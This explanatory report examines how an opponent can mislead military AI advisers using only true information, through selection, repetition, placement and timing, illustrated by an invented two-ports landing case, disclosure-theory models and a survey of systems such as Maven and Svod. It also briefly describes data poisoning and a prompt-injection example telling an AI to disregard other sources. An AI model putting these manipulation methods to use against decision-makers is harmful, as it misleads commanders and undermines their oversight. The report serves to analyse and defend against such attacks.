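# Steering an opponent's AI advisers with selected true information

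## What it means to steer an AI adviser with true information

Armed forces and intelligence services increasingly use AI systems to search, rank and summarise reports before a commander decides. An AI adviser is a model-based system that gathers, ranks or summarises information, or recommends actions, for a human decision-maker. An opponent can try to mislead such a system with forgeries, or with truth-only manipulation, which uses only true statements or real events to steer a reader to a conclusion that the full evidence does not support. The sender is the party that chooses what to show, and the receiver is the person or model that draws conclusions from it. Counterdeception is the work of detecting an opponent's deception, limiting its effect or exploiting it. It can often start from a false item, such as a forged order or a dummy tank, but truth-only manipulation contains no false item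 to find.

In an invented case, a commander has one mobile brigade to protect two ports, one in the north and one in the south, a long day's drive apart. The opponent, across a strait, plans to land in the south. For two weeks it moves real landing barges by daylight in the waters opposite the northern port. Residents film them, local papers report them, and a shipping bulletin carries a warning for fishermen to keep clear. The preparations in the south go on at night and leave little public evidence: a tender for bridging equipment, a notice closing one berth, and a hospital's cancellation of staff leave. The commander asks the AI adviser where the landing will come. Every item in the adviser's feed is accurate, but it answers, with sources, that the north is more likely and recommends sending the brigade there. The commander follows the recommendation.

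### From collection to decision

There are seven steps from the barges to the order, and the opponent can influence the process in four ways: selection (which true facts reach the system), repetition (how often each one appears), placement (the outlet, wording and sequence in which each one appears) and timing (when each one arrives).

The system first collects news, posts, bulletins, sensor data and reports from its own side into a store of, say, 200,000 documents. Selection has most of its effect at this stage. The opponent shows the northern barges and hides the southern work, so the store fills with documents about the barges and holds almost nothing about the southern work. Repetition also affects what the store contains. If forty residents film a single convoy and twenty papers write about it, the store gains sixty documents about the same convoy.

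Retrieval then picks the documents in the store that seem to fit the question. A common method converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and selects the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. A question about where the opponent is preparing to land is close to a newspaper story about landing barges but far from a tender for bridging equipment, even though a logistics officer might have seen that the tender mattered. Omission, the absence of relevant true information from what the receiver sees, can therefore occur without anyone hiding anything, because retrieval may never select a relevant document that is in the store.

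Ranking orders the retrieved documents by closeness to the question, date, the standing of the source, or some mixture of these. If retrieval finds eighty documents and the model gets only the top ten, the eleventh cannot affect its advice. Placement has most of its effect at this stage, because a document's outlet and wording help determine its rank. Near-copies of one story can take up nine of the ten places. If the ranking favours recent documents, a burst of true reports on the morning of the decision pushes older ones down.

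The ten documents go into the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it composes an answer. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model answers from documents fetched for the question instead of relying only on what it learned in training. A language model alone has no information about last night's barges, while a RAG system fetches this morning's reports and answers from those. Its answers are therefore current, and a user can check the sources. But anyone who influences the fetched documents also influences the answer, without changing the model. Placement matters a second time here because the documents appear in some order within the context.

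The summary reduces nine documents about the north and one about the closed southern berth to a paragraph on the north with half a sentence on the south. The documents establish that barges are in the north, but not that a landing will follow there. A model that writes as though they establish both shows unsupported acceptance, which means accepting a claim that the evidence shown does not establish, even if the claim happens to be true. The recommendation builds on the summary and no longer mentions the tender or the hospital.

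The commander makes the final decision, but this offers less protection than one might hope. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military risk, argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warn that although an adviser makes double-checking easier in principle, officers may check less because they assume the system has already done it. In the invented case, opening the cited articles would not have helped much, because they are real. The commander needed to ask about the south, and nothing on the screen prompted that question. Timing affects people too, since a true report that arrives at eight cannot change an order that had to go out at six.

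The likelihood ratio measures how far the barges should have moved the commander's judgement. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the commander begins with even odds between north and south. If the landing is coming in the north, barges will very probably show up there, say with probability 0.9. If it is coming in the south, and the opponent gives no thought to who is watching, barges in the north are unlikely, say 0.1. The ratio is then 9, and the probability of a northern landing rises from 50 to 90 per cent. But an opponent who wants the brigade out of the way has a good reason to send barges north even when landing in the south. If the second probability is therefore 0.6, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the probability of a northern landing to 60 per cent.

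Both readers see the same photographs. A naive reader treats them as all the evidence there is and arrives at a figure near 90, while a sceptical reader arrives at one closer to 60 because it considers what the sender may have withheld and why it chose to show the rest.

Even the sceptical reader can miscalculate when reports repeat one another. Nine independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would combine to a ratio of about 38, or a 97 per cent probability for the north. But nine reports of the same convoy are worth little more than one. Source dependence is the degree to which several reports derive from one origin and so add little to each other. A system that misses it will turn weak evidence into near-certainty, even if every report is true.

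### What truth-only manipulation is not

Disinformation, in its narrow sense, is false content that someone spreads on purpose. Some definitions include any misleading content, so they would cover the northern barges. The narrow sense is more useful to a defender, because a check that catches a forged photograph won't catch a genuine one used to mislead.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an opponent corrupts a model's training data so that the model learns subtly wrong behaviour that is hard to detect afterwards. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should covertly do this to its adversaries' military AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish poisoning from misleading inputs during operations, and truth-only manipulation belongs in the second category. Their example of a misleading input is spoofed sensor data, which is false,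 but the category should also include true inputs that mislead, such as a genuine sensor reading of a real barge.

Prompt injection differs from truth-only manipulation because it relies on instructions. Someone plants text in a document in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction rather than as information. The text might, for instance, tell any AI system reading the page to disregard other sources. Truth-only manipulation contains no instructions, so even a model that follows its operators' orders perfectly and ignores everyone else's can still be led to recommend sending the brigade north.

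Steering an AI adviser with true information is most similar to paltering, the old human habit of misleading someone with true statements. For example, a man selling a car with a failing gearbox palters if he answers a question about problems by saying, truthfully, that the car started every morning last winter. Most truth-only manipulation in words is paltering, but some truth-only manipulation is not. Paltering requires a speaker who makes statements, whereas the barges are an event, and the newspapers that reported them did not intend to mislead anyone. A sender can also manipulate using only other people's honest statements, by choosing which ones to pass on.

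Intent helps determine whether a biased feed counts as steering, but it has much less effect on the damage. A feed that an indifferent supplier has curated badly can be just as biased as one that an opponent has arranged, and can send the brigade to the same wrong place. In that case there is no opponent behind the feed to catch, but several of the same defences would apply.

### Borderline cases

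A workable test is to imagine a fact-checker who has full access to both sides' records and checks each item in the feed. If the checker finds nothing false, but the adviser still reaches a conclusion that the whole record does not support, the manipulation is truth-only. The test is hard to apply in four kinds of case.

Real military movements pass the check for false items even when a commander stages them for the other side to see. If the commander moves barges, for example, the barges are real and are where they appear to be. The purpose is to deceive, but the feed items contain no claim about purpose. A canvas landing craft fails the check, as does radio traffic from a headquarters that does not exist, because each involves a false claim that the checker can strike out.

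True content posted from fake accounts is a hybrid that only partly passes the check. If an intelligence officer posts a genuine video of the convoy under the name of an invented local fisherman, the checker leaves the video alone and strikes out the fisherman. False names also create a false appearance of independence, because ten invented fishermen look like ten witnesses. Results from such operations are some evidence of how selected truths affect a reader. They are weaker evidence of how hard the operation is to stop, because a defender can investigate who is posting, an option the barges don't offer.

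Someone can also pad a true document with text written for a ranking system, such as strings of likely search phrases, that human readers wouldn't want but that raises the document in the results. This counts as truth-only manipulation, and works largely through placement, as long as the padding asserts nothing false and gives the model no instruction. If the padding contains an instruction, it becomes prompt injection. Padding may be easy to detect, so an experiment that relies on it shows how far ranking can shift an answer, but not that the shift would remain after filtering.

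Rewording is the hardest to check. A reworded report counts as true if it claims nothing that the original does not support. "Forty barges left harbour on Tuesday" can become "On Tuesday a fleet of forty barges put to sea", but not "the invasion fleet put to sea", because the original does not mention an invasion. Two honest checkers might disagree about wordings between these, such as "massing" or "unprecedented". Researchers often have a language model do the rewording, and the result is then evidence about true content only if somebody made sure that the model did not change the facts.

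### Who uses AI advisers now

The best-documented adviser is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. It combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and helps them choose targets faster. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a first Army experiment in 2020 "did not go especially well", but that in 2022 a team of 20 at the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for the system.

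Use of Maven has grown quickly since then. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's count of about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. Another official credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, which took place between those two counts. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the services to make Maven a formal programme of record. The officials who gave these figures were praising the system, and the user counts don't measure how many people act on a machine-written summary and how many look at a map.

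Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Fewer separate systems may mean fewer chances for one system's picture to contradict another's, though that depends on how much the old systems shared their inputs. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven during Epic Fury. A general-purpose language model, the kind of system on which researchers can run controlled experiments, is therefore already part of the process. AI has also begun to work on the recommendation step. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system tasked with building courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025.

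Russia's counterpart is Svod, a family of linked digital services. In Sotak's interview for the newspaper Kommersant, *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»* (2026), the deputy defence minister, Dmitry Shcherbinin, said that all six groupings of Russian forces were using Svod to some extent by September 2026. He stressed that it provides situational awareness and does not automate command. A field commander, Major General Konstantin Nechaev, had made a stronger claim in July, telling the defence minister that Svod had made automated fire on the enemy possible, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Минобороны РФ* (2026). Svod processes satellite data, aerial photographs and reconnaissance reports, using AI among other methods, according to the same newspaper.

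The Russian ministry also runs language-model tools at headquarters. *Russia's Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption* (Khomyakov, 2026) reports more than 2,000 users in over 35 central command bodies for a reference and recommendation system, and more than 1,400 for a platform of AI agents. Both are for work with restricted official documents. Some of the AI for battlefield decisions is in combat trials, according to RIA Novosti's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ для принятия решений* (2026). Svod keeps all the data it receives from external sources, and TASS's *Svod system data can be used to train military AIs* quotes Shcherbinin on the plan to train military neural networks with that data. A slanted but truthful feed could therefore influence both today's commander and a later model, and there would be no corrupt records to find.

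Apart from Nechaev's remark and the list of inputs, all of these Russian claims go back to Shcherbinin. Four outlets reported them, all on 24 November, but because they share a source, the claims are about as well supported as one official's word.

There is less public evidence about China, and most of it is doctrinal. In *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, Watson (2026) places decision-support systems at the centre of what Chinese strategists call intelligentized warfare, with more emphasis on fusing data and automating command than on autonomous weapons. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that AI analysis creates an opening for data corruption as a military strategy. They count China, Russia and Israel among the states adopting such systems, and note that even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

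Israel's systems work differently from a chatbot that answers questions from stored documents. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender, which gives individual people a risk score based on patterns in phone calls, message records, social media connections and changes of address, and ranks them for possible attack. Its companion, Gospel, does something similar for buildings and infrastructure, using drone footage, intercepts and surveillance data. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Both systems count as AI advisers because they rank and recommend. But an experiment in which a language model reads ten news reports is weak evidence about a score computed from phone records, and applying results from one to the other requires an argument.

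### Why open sources are the most exposed

Many of these systems take in material that anyone can write. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list social media feeds and information pulled straight from the internet among a military adviser's inputs. Wood and colleagues report that MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, combines satellites and radars with sources as informal as social media posts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a typical use in which the system builds its ranked target list from intercepted communications, satellite images and posts by nearby civilians who report unusual military movement. US military planners increasingly depend on social media and online news to understand civilian populations and follow an adversary's messaging, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

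Demand for data is likely to grow. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a cycle in which more data makes the tools more useful, and more useful tools make officers want to connect more sources. They regard this as a strength, and it probably is for ammunition resupply, one of their case studies. But when the question is about an opponent's intentions, each new public source also gives the opponent another place to put information.

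The obvious reason for the exposure is that open sources are easy to reach. The opponent needs an agent or a break-in to place a report in a classified database, but only a press office to place one in a news feed. The opponent can also manipulate satellites and radars using only true information, as the barges show, but each repetition takes fuel, crews and equipment that it may want elsewhere, while copying a true article costs almost nothing. The origin of an open-source report is also often hard to see, since twenty papers may rewrite one agency report and only some of them mention it. Finally, the filters that defenders put on open sources mostly look for fakes. The War on the Rocks article describes synthetic content flooding these channels and recommends that the military field AI agents to sift through it, but agents that removed every fake would still leave all sixty documents about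 the northern convoy in place.

The Russian headquarters tools are far less exposed to this kind of steering, because they work on restricted documents that an outsider cannot easily add to. But if a staff officer bases a restricted assessment on open reporting, any slant in that reporting enters the restricted collection too, where it appears to come from a more trustworthy source.

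## What theory says about selected and well-timed truth

In the case of the two ports, the sceptical reader's 60 per cent depended on a guess about how likely the opponent was to stage barges in the north. Since the early 1980s economists have studied what a reader should conclude when an interested party picks the evidence, and in their models the reader can often calculate that likelihood. Most of the models concern salesmen, companies and investors. They also apply to an opponent and an AI adviser because the sender in them can leave things out but cannot lie.

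### Three readers of the same three reports

Suppose a defence ministry watches ten indicators of an attack, such as the opening of a field hospital or the cancellation of soldiers' leave. Each indicator is positive with probability 0.6 before a real attack and 0.3 during an exercise, independently of the others. The ministry's prior probability of an attack, before it sees any indicator, is 0.2. This time it is an exercise, and three of the ten indicators are positive. The opponent wants the ministry to expect an attack, perhaps so that it wears out its reserves on a false alarm. The opponent controls what the ministry's AI adviser sees and shows it only the three positive indicators.

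The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

A naive reader sees three positives. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3 = 2, so together they multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The odds become 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is a probability of about 0.67.

A reader of all ten indicators also counts the seven negatives. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and seven of them multiply to about 0.020. The ten indicators together therefore have a ratio of 8 × 0.020 = 0.16. The odds fall to 0.04, which is a probability of about 1 in 26. If the opponent hides the seven negative reports, all of them true, the reader instead puts the odds at two to one in favour.

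A sceptical reader doesn't see the other seven either, but knows that the opponent shows three positives whenever it has at least three. So this reader learns only that at least three of the ten were positive. Before an attack, the chance of two or fewer positives is 0.0001 + 0.0016 + 0.0106 = 0.012, so the chance of at least three is 0.988. In an exercise, the chance of two or fewer is 0.028 + 0.121 + 0.233 = 0.383, so the chance of at least three is 0.617. The likelihood ratio is 0.988/0.617 = 1.6, and the odds become 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4, a probability of about 0.29.

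Scepticism closes much of the gap between 0.67 and 0.04 but not all of it, because reasoning cannot recover what the seven reports would have shown. It does remove the bias, since an attack follows 29 per cent of the times that the sceptical reader sees three positives. When the opponent cannot find three, which happens in 38 per cent of exercises and hardly ever before an attack, the sceptical reader's estimate drops below 0.01. The naive reader estimates 0.67 whenever it sees three positives, and its average error does not shrink over repeated occasions.

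The reverse case is more frightening for most defence ministries. Suppose an attack is coming, six indicators are positive, and the opponent shows only the four negatives. A reader who saw all ten would put the probability of attack at 0.63. The naive reader puts it at 0.03. A sceptical reader who knows that the opponent shows four negatives whenever it has them puts it at 0.14. That is nearly five times the naive figure but still below the prior of 0.2, and a ministry probably wouldn't mobilise in response.

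### When withholding fails

The figure of 0.29 depends on the opponent's habit of showing three positives and no more. If the ministry instead knows that the opponent holds all ten results, can show as many as it likes, and wants to look threatening, it should expect the opponent to show every positive. The ministry should then count the seven missing results as negatives, and it arrives at 0.04 without having seen them.

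Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed how it works for sellers. Suppose a seller's product has a quality score from 1 to 10, and the buyer knows that the seller has the score and can prove it. A seller with a 10 shows it. Silence therefore means 9 or less, so a seller with a 9 does better by showing it than by being grouped with lower-scoring sellers. Silence then means 8 or less, and the argument repeats until only a seller with a 1 has no reason to show the score.

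Milgrom proved the result for a salesman who may make any true statement, however vague. If the salesman claims that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer infers that it only just meets it. In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The buyer always assumes the worst the statement allows, and the salesman can do no better than disclose everything.

Milgrom was explicit that this result requires the buyer to be able to check each statement and also the claim that the salesman has nothing more to report. No opponent will prove that it has nothing more to report, and an adviser that reads a news feed cannot demand such proof. The result therefore does not carry over to intelligence, where it would make truth-only manipulation hardly worth attempting.

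Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, when releasing it would not harm the business itself. One answer is that investors don't know whether the managers have any news, so they can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has nothing to report.

A small example shows how little uncertainty this takes. An opponent that wants to look strong may have an inspection report on one of its divisions, with a readiness score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver thinks the report exists with probability p. The opponent hides every score below some threshold t, and at the threshold it is indifferent between showing the score and saying nothing. So t must equal the average score that a sceptical receiver infers from silence:

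t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

If the receiver thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the report exists (p = 0.5), the threshold is 0.41, and the opponent hides the worst 41 per cent of scores. The opponent still hides the worst 24 per cent when p is 0.9 and the worst 9 per cent when p is 0.99, and unravelling is complete only when the receiver is certain that the report exists.

In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye assumed that some investors had a chance of finding out whether the company had received information. The more likely they were to find out, the lower the company's threshold for disclosure. By analogy, an intelligence service should benefit from learning that an opponent holds a certain report, even if the service never reads it.

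### More evidence than anyone can show

A sender can also withhold information in equilibrium when the receiver knows exactly how much the sender has, provided there is too much to pass on. In a second version of the sales model, Milgrom let the buyer take in only k of the salesman's N observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable. The ten-indicator example has this structure, with k = 3 and N = 10. An AI adviser with room for ten documents in its context faces a similar limit, but a ranking system selects the documents and the opponent can only influence the selection.

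Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, proved that if k stays fixed while N grows, the receiver ends up learning nothing. They measure informativeness as the correlation between the truth and what the receiver does, and it falls to zero. With enough observations to choose from, a sender can find k good ones whatever the truth is. The same thing happens to the three positives if the number of indicators changes and everything else stays as it was:

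| Indicators the opponent can choose from | Probability of attack for a sceptical reader who sees three positives |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.20 |

With 50 indicators, three accurate reports leave the sceptical reader's estimate at the prior. The naive reader gets 0.67 in every row. Open sources contain far more than 50 observations of almost anything, so a few true items chosen by an interested party should usually count for very little.

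The decline need not be steady. When N is modest, a sender who fails to find k good observations reveals a lot. With three slots, Farina and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.69 when the sender has three observations, 0.84 with ten and 0.22 with 50.

They then tested the theory on 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and drew 1, 3, 10 or 50 lettered balls from it. Balls marked A made up 45 per cent of the red urn and 10 per cent of the yellow one. The sender could show the receiver at most one ball in some sessions and at most three in others, and earned more when the receiver was more confident that the urn was red. The receiver knew how many balls the sender had drawn and earned more for an accurate guess.

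Receivers allowed for selection, but not enough. When the sender had drawn a single ball and showed an A, the average guess was a probability of 0.82 for red, which is exactly right. When the sender had picked that A from 50 balls, the average guess fell to 0.64. Given what these senders actually did, receivers should have lowered their guesses by about 26 points, but they lowered them by 17. In the other comparisons, they made between two-thirds and four-fifths of the necessary adjustment. They fell short even though the experimenters told them exactly how much evidence the sender had, and showed them the urn's true colour and all of the sender's balls after every round.

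The senders were more honest than the theory predicts. Most showed their best balls, but a minority, 9 per cent in one version of the game and 17 per cent in another, held back favourable balls that would have misled the receiver. Farina and colleagues call them deception-averse. They are the main reason why senders with three slots and 50 balls conveyed more information than predicted, with a correlation of 0.39 for an ideal reader instead of 0.22. A defence ministry planning a landing is unlikely to be deception-averse, so the theory may be a better guide to how it would select information than the behaviour of the student senders.

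In the experiment, a full report was not a sign of candour. Senders with 10 or 50 balls filled between 95 and 100 per cent of their slots. Senders with no choice of balls filled only about two-thirds, because their only tool was to conceal balls by leaving slots empty.

### Making one situation look like another

An opponent need not reduce the evidence to a handful of items. It can leave a large and varied body of reports in place and remove only some of them. Suppose a share p of all reports is positive, and the sender hides a fraction e of all reports, every one of them negative. The number of positives stays the same while the total shrinks to 1 − e of what it was, so the positive share rises from p to

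p / (1 − e)

If 300 of 1,000 reports are positive and the sender hides 400 of the negative ones (e = 0.4), 600 reports remain and the positive share rises from 0.3 to 0.5. An adviser that wrote "half of all available reports show preparations" would be describing its feed correctly.

The formula works until the negatives run out, at e = 1 − p. To reach a target share q, the sender has to hide a fraction e = 1 − p/q of all reports. Going from 0.3 to 0.6 means hiding half of them. Rare events require more hiding, and raising a share from 0.05 to 0.5 means hiding 90 per cent of all reports. An opponent can perhaps do that if the reports are press releases from one ministry it controls, but probably not if they come from a thousand independent residents with telephones, unless the ranking system leaves the negatives out of the context.

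*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) models a sender who holds a large dataset and can drop any observations before showing it to a receiver, who expects this. The receiver sees all the observations that remain but doesn't know how many the sender started with. Gao shows that in the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, a sender with an unfavourable truth drops observations until the rest look exactly like the complete dataset of a sender with a more favourable truth.

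In the indicator example, 1,000 observations of an exercise contain about 300 positives and 700 negatives. The sender keeps all the positives and 200 of the negatives. The remaining 500 observations are 60 per cent positive, as 500 observations before a real attack would be. The manipulated record contains plenty of contrary evidence, so it would pass a check for one-sidedness. With only two possible truths, the sender does no worse by leaving in some unfavourable items than by removing them all, and with three or more, leaving some in can be strictly better.

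The disguise requires the sender to discard data. Here it needed 1,000 observations to imitate 500, a factor of two. Gao calls this the distinguishability factor and shows that it depends only on the type of observation with the highest ratio of frequency in the better state to frequency in the worse one. In this example that type is positives, which make up 0.6 of the record before an attack and 0.3 in an exercise, and 0.6/0.3 = 2. If some event made up 10 per cent of pre-attack records and 1 per cent of exercise records, the factor would rise to ten, and the sender would have to discard nine-tenths of its data.

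Because the composition of the trimmed record is perfect, its size is the only possible sign of trimming. This is bad for honest senders with little data. A small country facing a real attack might pass on all 50 of its observations in the hope of getting help. A larger country might watch an exercise, collect 100 observations and discard half. The receiver can't tell these two cases apart, so it has to allow for both.

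Gao works through a case with a factor of 1.5, even prior odds, and datasets that are most often about half the maximum size. A flawless-looking record of less than a third of the maximum lowers the receiver's belief that the truth is favourable from 50 per cent to 31. The receiver believes the record completely only if it exceeds two-thirds of the maximum, because a sender with an unfavourable truth could not have produced one that large. This benefits senders who have large datasets and something to hide, and harms candid senders who have small ones.

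The most uncomfortable result for a defender is that nobody can tell from the data alone whether a sender has dropped anything. As Gao points out, an observer needs some prior idea of how much data the sender should have. If the receiver knows the amount exactly, the scheme unravels as it does in the older models. An analyst who confirmed each of the 500 observations would have no grounds for suspicion unless they knew that the same sources normally produce 1,000.

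### When suspicion hurts the sender

So far, the receiver's uncertainty about what the sender holds has helped the sender. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that it can also hurt the sender. In the paper's model, a sender publicly commits to a test and reveals the result. It can then run further tests in private and publish only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many further tests the sender can run.

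Their leading example can be put in military terms. A government wants its neighbour to relax during manoeuvres and invites it to send observers. The neighbour can stay on full alert, relax partly or stand down, which are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the government. The neighbour stays on alert if it puts the probability that the manoeuvres are harmless below one-third, stands down if it puts it above two-thirds, and relaxes partly in between. Suppose its initial estimate is one-half. If the government could bind itself to this one visit, its best visit would leave the neighbour's estimate at one-third half the time and at two-thirds the other half. That is worth 2.5 on average if the neighbour picks the more relaxed option when it is indifferent, compared with 1.5 for showing the neighbour everything.

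But when the visit leaves the neighbour's estimate at one-third, the government is tempted to commission a second, conclusive inspection and publish the result only if the manoeuvres are harmless. A trusting neighbour would then stand down if the report appeared and stay partly relaxed if it didn't. A neighbour that foresees this treats the lack of a second report as a bad sign, which makes the first visit less useful to the government.

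Dai and colleagues prove that if the neighbour's uncertainty is spread widely enough, for instance over every number of extra inspections from zero to some large n, the government cannot get its 2.5 in any equilibrium. If there is no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which the government reveals everything. If the neighbour knows the exact number, the problem disappears, because the government can carry out that many inspections, including useless ones, and publish them all to prove that it is hiding nothing.

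This is compatible with Dye and Gao, because the comparison is different. The receiver's uncertainty leaves a sender better off than it would be under full disclosure, but worse off than a sender that could commit in advance to limits on what it releases. An opponent with many ways of releasing true information may therefore be less persuasive than one with few, if the receiver is sceptical enough to wonder what else the opponent could have released.

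### Steering by timing alone

A sender who releases both favourable and unfavourable news can still steer the receiver by releasing the favourable news sooner. *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) models a sender whose every message is true when it is sent.

Suppose a coastal missile battery alternates between ready to fire ("on") and stood down ("off"). It turns on at rate λ and off at rate μ. With λ = 1 and μ = 2 per day, an "off" spell lasts a day on average and an "on" spell half a day, so the battery is on λ/(λ + μ) = 1/3 of the time. The opponent wants ships to stay away, so it wants the receiver to believe the battery is on. It releases true updates at random moments, at rate s while the battery is on and at rate c while it is off. The receiver follows a common rule in engineering and believes the latest update until the next one arrives,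 so it can be wrong only if the battery has changed state since the last update.

The model gives the proportion of time in each combination of battery state and receiver belief. The formulas for these proportions have the same denominator, κ = (λ + μ)(μc + λs + cs). If the opponent sends "on" updates at rate 9 and "off" updates at rate 1, κ = 3 × (2 + 9 + 9) = 60.

| Battery | Receiver believes | Formula | Share of time in the example |
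|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | μc(μ + s)/κ | 22/60 = 37% |
| Off | On | μλs/κ | 18/60 = 30% |
| On | Off | μλc/κ | 2/60 = 3% |
| On | On | λs(λ + c)/κ | 18/60 = 30% |

The receiver believes the battery is ready ("on") 60 per cent of the time, though it is ready 33 per cent of the time. While the battery is ready, "on" reports arrive every two hours and 40 minutes on average. When it stands down, the last "on" report stays the latest for much longer, and often the battery is ready again before any "off" report appears. If the opponent had split the same total rate evenly between "on" and "off" reports, five and five, the receiver would have believed "on" 33 per cent of the time and been right 83 per cent of the time.

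With the lopsided rates it is right 67 per cent of the time, which is exactly what it would achieve by ignoring every message and always answering "off". The opponent has chosen its rates to produce this tie. Gundogan and Bastopcu assume that the receiver ignores a sender whose messages leave it worse off, and derive the lowest "off" rate that avoids this:

c_min = qμ/(1 − q) − λ

Here q is the weight that the receiver puts on being right when the truth is "off", and 1 − q is the weight on being right when it is "on". If both kinds of error count equally, q is one-half and c_min = 2 − 1 = 1. They prove that the sender does best by devoting this minimum to unwelcome news and the rest to welcome news, so the best division of a total of ten is nine for welcome news and one for unwelcome news. The sender then gets all the benefit of the communication.

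If the opponent went further, with 9.5 and 0.5, the receiver would be right only 56 per cent of the time. A receiver that checked past advice against what happened would then stop listening, but the opponent needn't respect the minimum if the receiver never checks.

The model's main limit is that its receiver ignores silence. Gundogan and Bastopcu acknowledge that a fully rational receiver would do better, because when "on" reports normally come every few hours, a long gap suggests that the battery has stood down. They leave this receiver for future work, but its performance can be calculated for the rates in the example. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the battery is still on falls below one-half after about 4.7 hours without a report. A receiver who goes back to "off" then believes "on" about 30 per cent of the time and is right about 86 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent. That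 is slightly better than following the latest report from an even-handed sender, because silence is more informative when the reporting is more lopsided.

The receiver has to know both rates to do this, and an opponent that expected such a receiver would pick different rates. An AI adviser has a further practical problem because its retrieval system finds documents, and nobody files a document to record that no photograph of the battery has appeared since noon. Unless someone designs the adviser to track when reports usually come, it will behave like the receiver that believes the latest report.

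### What the models assume

The sceptical readers in these models know the prior, how often each indicator is positive before an attack and in an exercise, and what strategy the sender follows, and they combine all this without error. In most of the models they also know how much evidence exists or how likely each amount is. The students in the experiment had nearly all of this information and still adjusted too little. An AI adviser in an operations centre has much less of it. The theory predicts what a naive and a sceptical reader would each conclude (0.67 and 0.29 in the first example), but it doesn't establish which of them a given language model resembles, or whether that changes when the question is phrased differently.

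In *Frequentist Persuasion*, Sood and Best (2025) relax the assumption about strategy. Their receiver knows nothing about the sender's methods or motives and learns from a record of past messages and what turned out to be true, which is closer to how one might calibrate a decision aid. As the record grows, the outcome approaches the one with a fully rational receiver. In standard examples that outcome is poor for the receiver because the sender takes all the gains, as in the timing model. For many problems of this kind, the receiver does best with a record of limited length. A short record makes its judgements erratic, so the sender has to send more informative messages to be sure of convincing it. A longer record would still be better if the sender's behaviour were fixed, but the sender adapts to the record's length.

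Several of the models also assume commitment, meaning that the sender fixes its policy in advance and sticks to it. Sood and Best's sender behaves the same way on the decisive day as it did in the past record, and Gundogan and Bastopcu's never changes its two rates. A wartime opponent might report even-handedly for a year to build a good record with the adviser, then change its policy on the morning of the landing. These models don't cover that case, and their receivers would be very vulnerable to it.

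It also matters who can commit to a strategy. In *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020) study senders with unforgeable evidence and find that the power to commit can improve a sender's results without limit, compared with what it gets when neither side can commit. But finding the best policy, or even one reasonably close to it, is computationally intractable in general. This result concerns worst cases, and an opponent can do harm without the best policy. Still, it means a real opponent may not follow the optimal strategy that a sceptical reader is trying to correct for.

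The receiver also knows what the sender wants. A salesman always wants to sell, so the buyer knows which way to discount his claims. But an opponent massing troops may want to look threatening to win concessions, or harmless to achieve surprise. A ministry that thinks the opponent is exaggerating should discount three positive indicators, while one that thinks it is hiding an attack should find them more alarming, because they emerged despite its efforts to hide them. If the ministry guesses the motive wrongly, adjusting for it can lead further from the truth than taking the indicators at face value.

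The evidence in the models is tidier than in a real feed. Each observation is already marked as positive or negative, whereas a real adviser has to decide whether a notice closing one berth is an indicator at all. Observations are also independent given the truth, so the models don't cover a reader who counts one convoy sixty times. Finally, there is only one sender, with no rival to publish what it hides, and the receiver doesn't collect its own sample.

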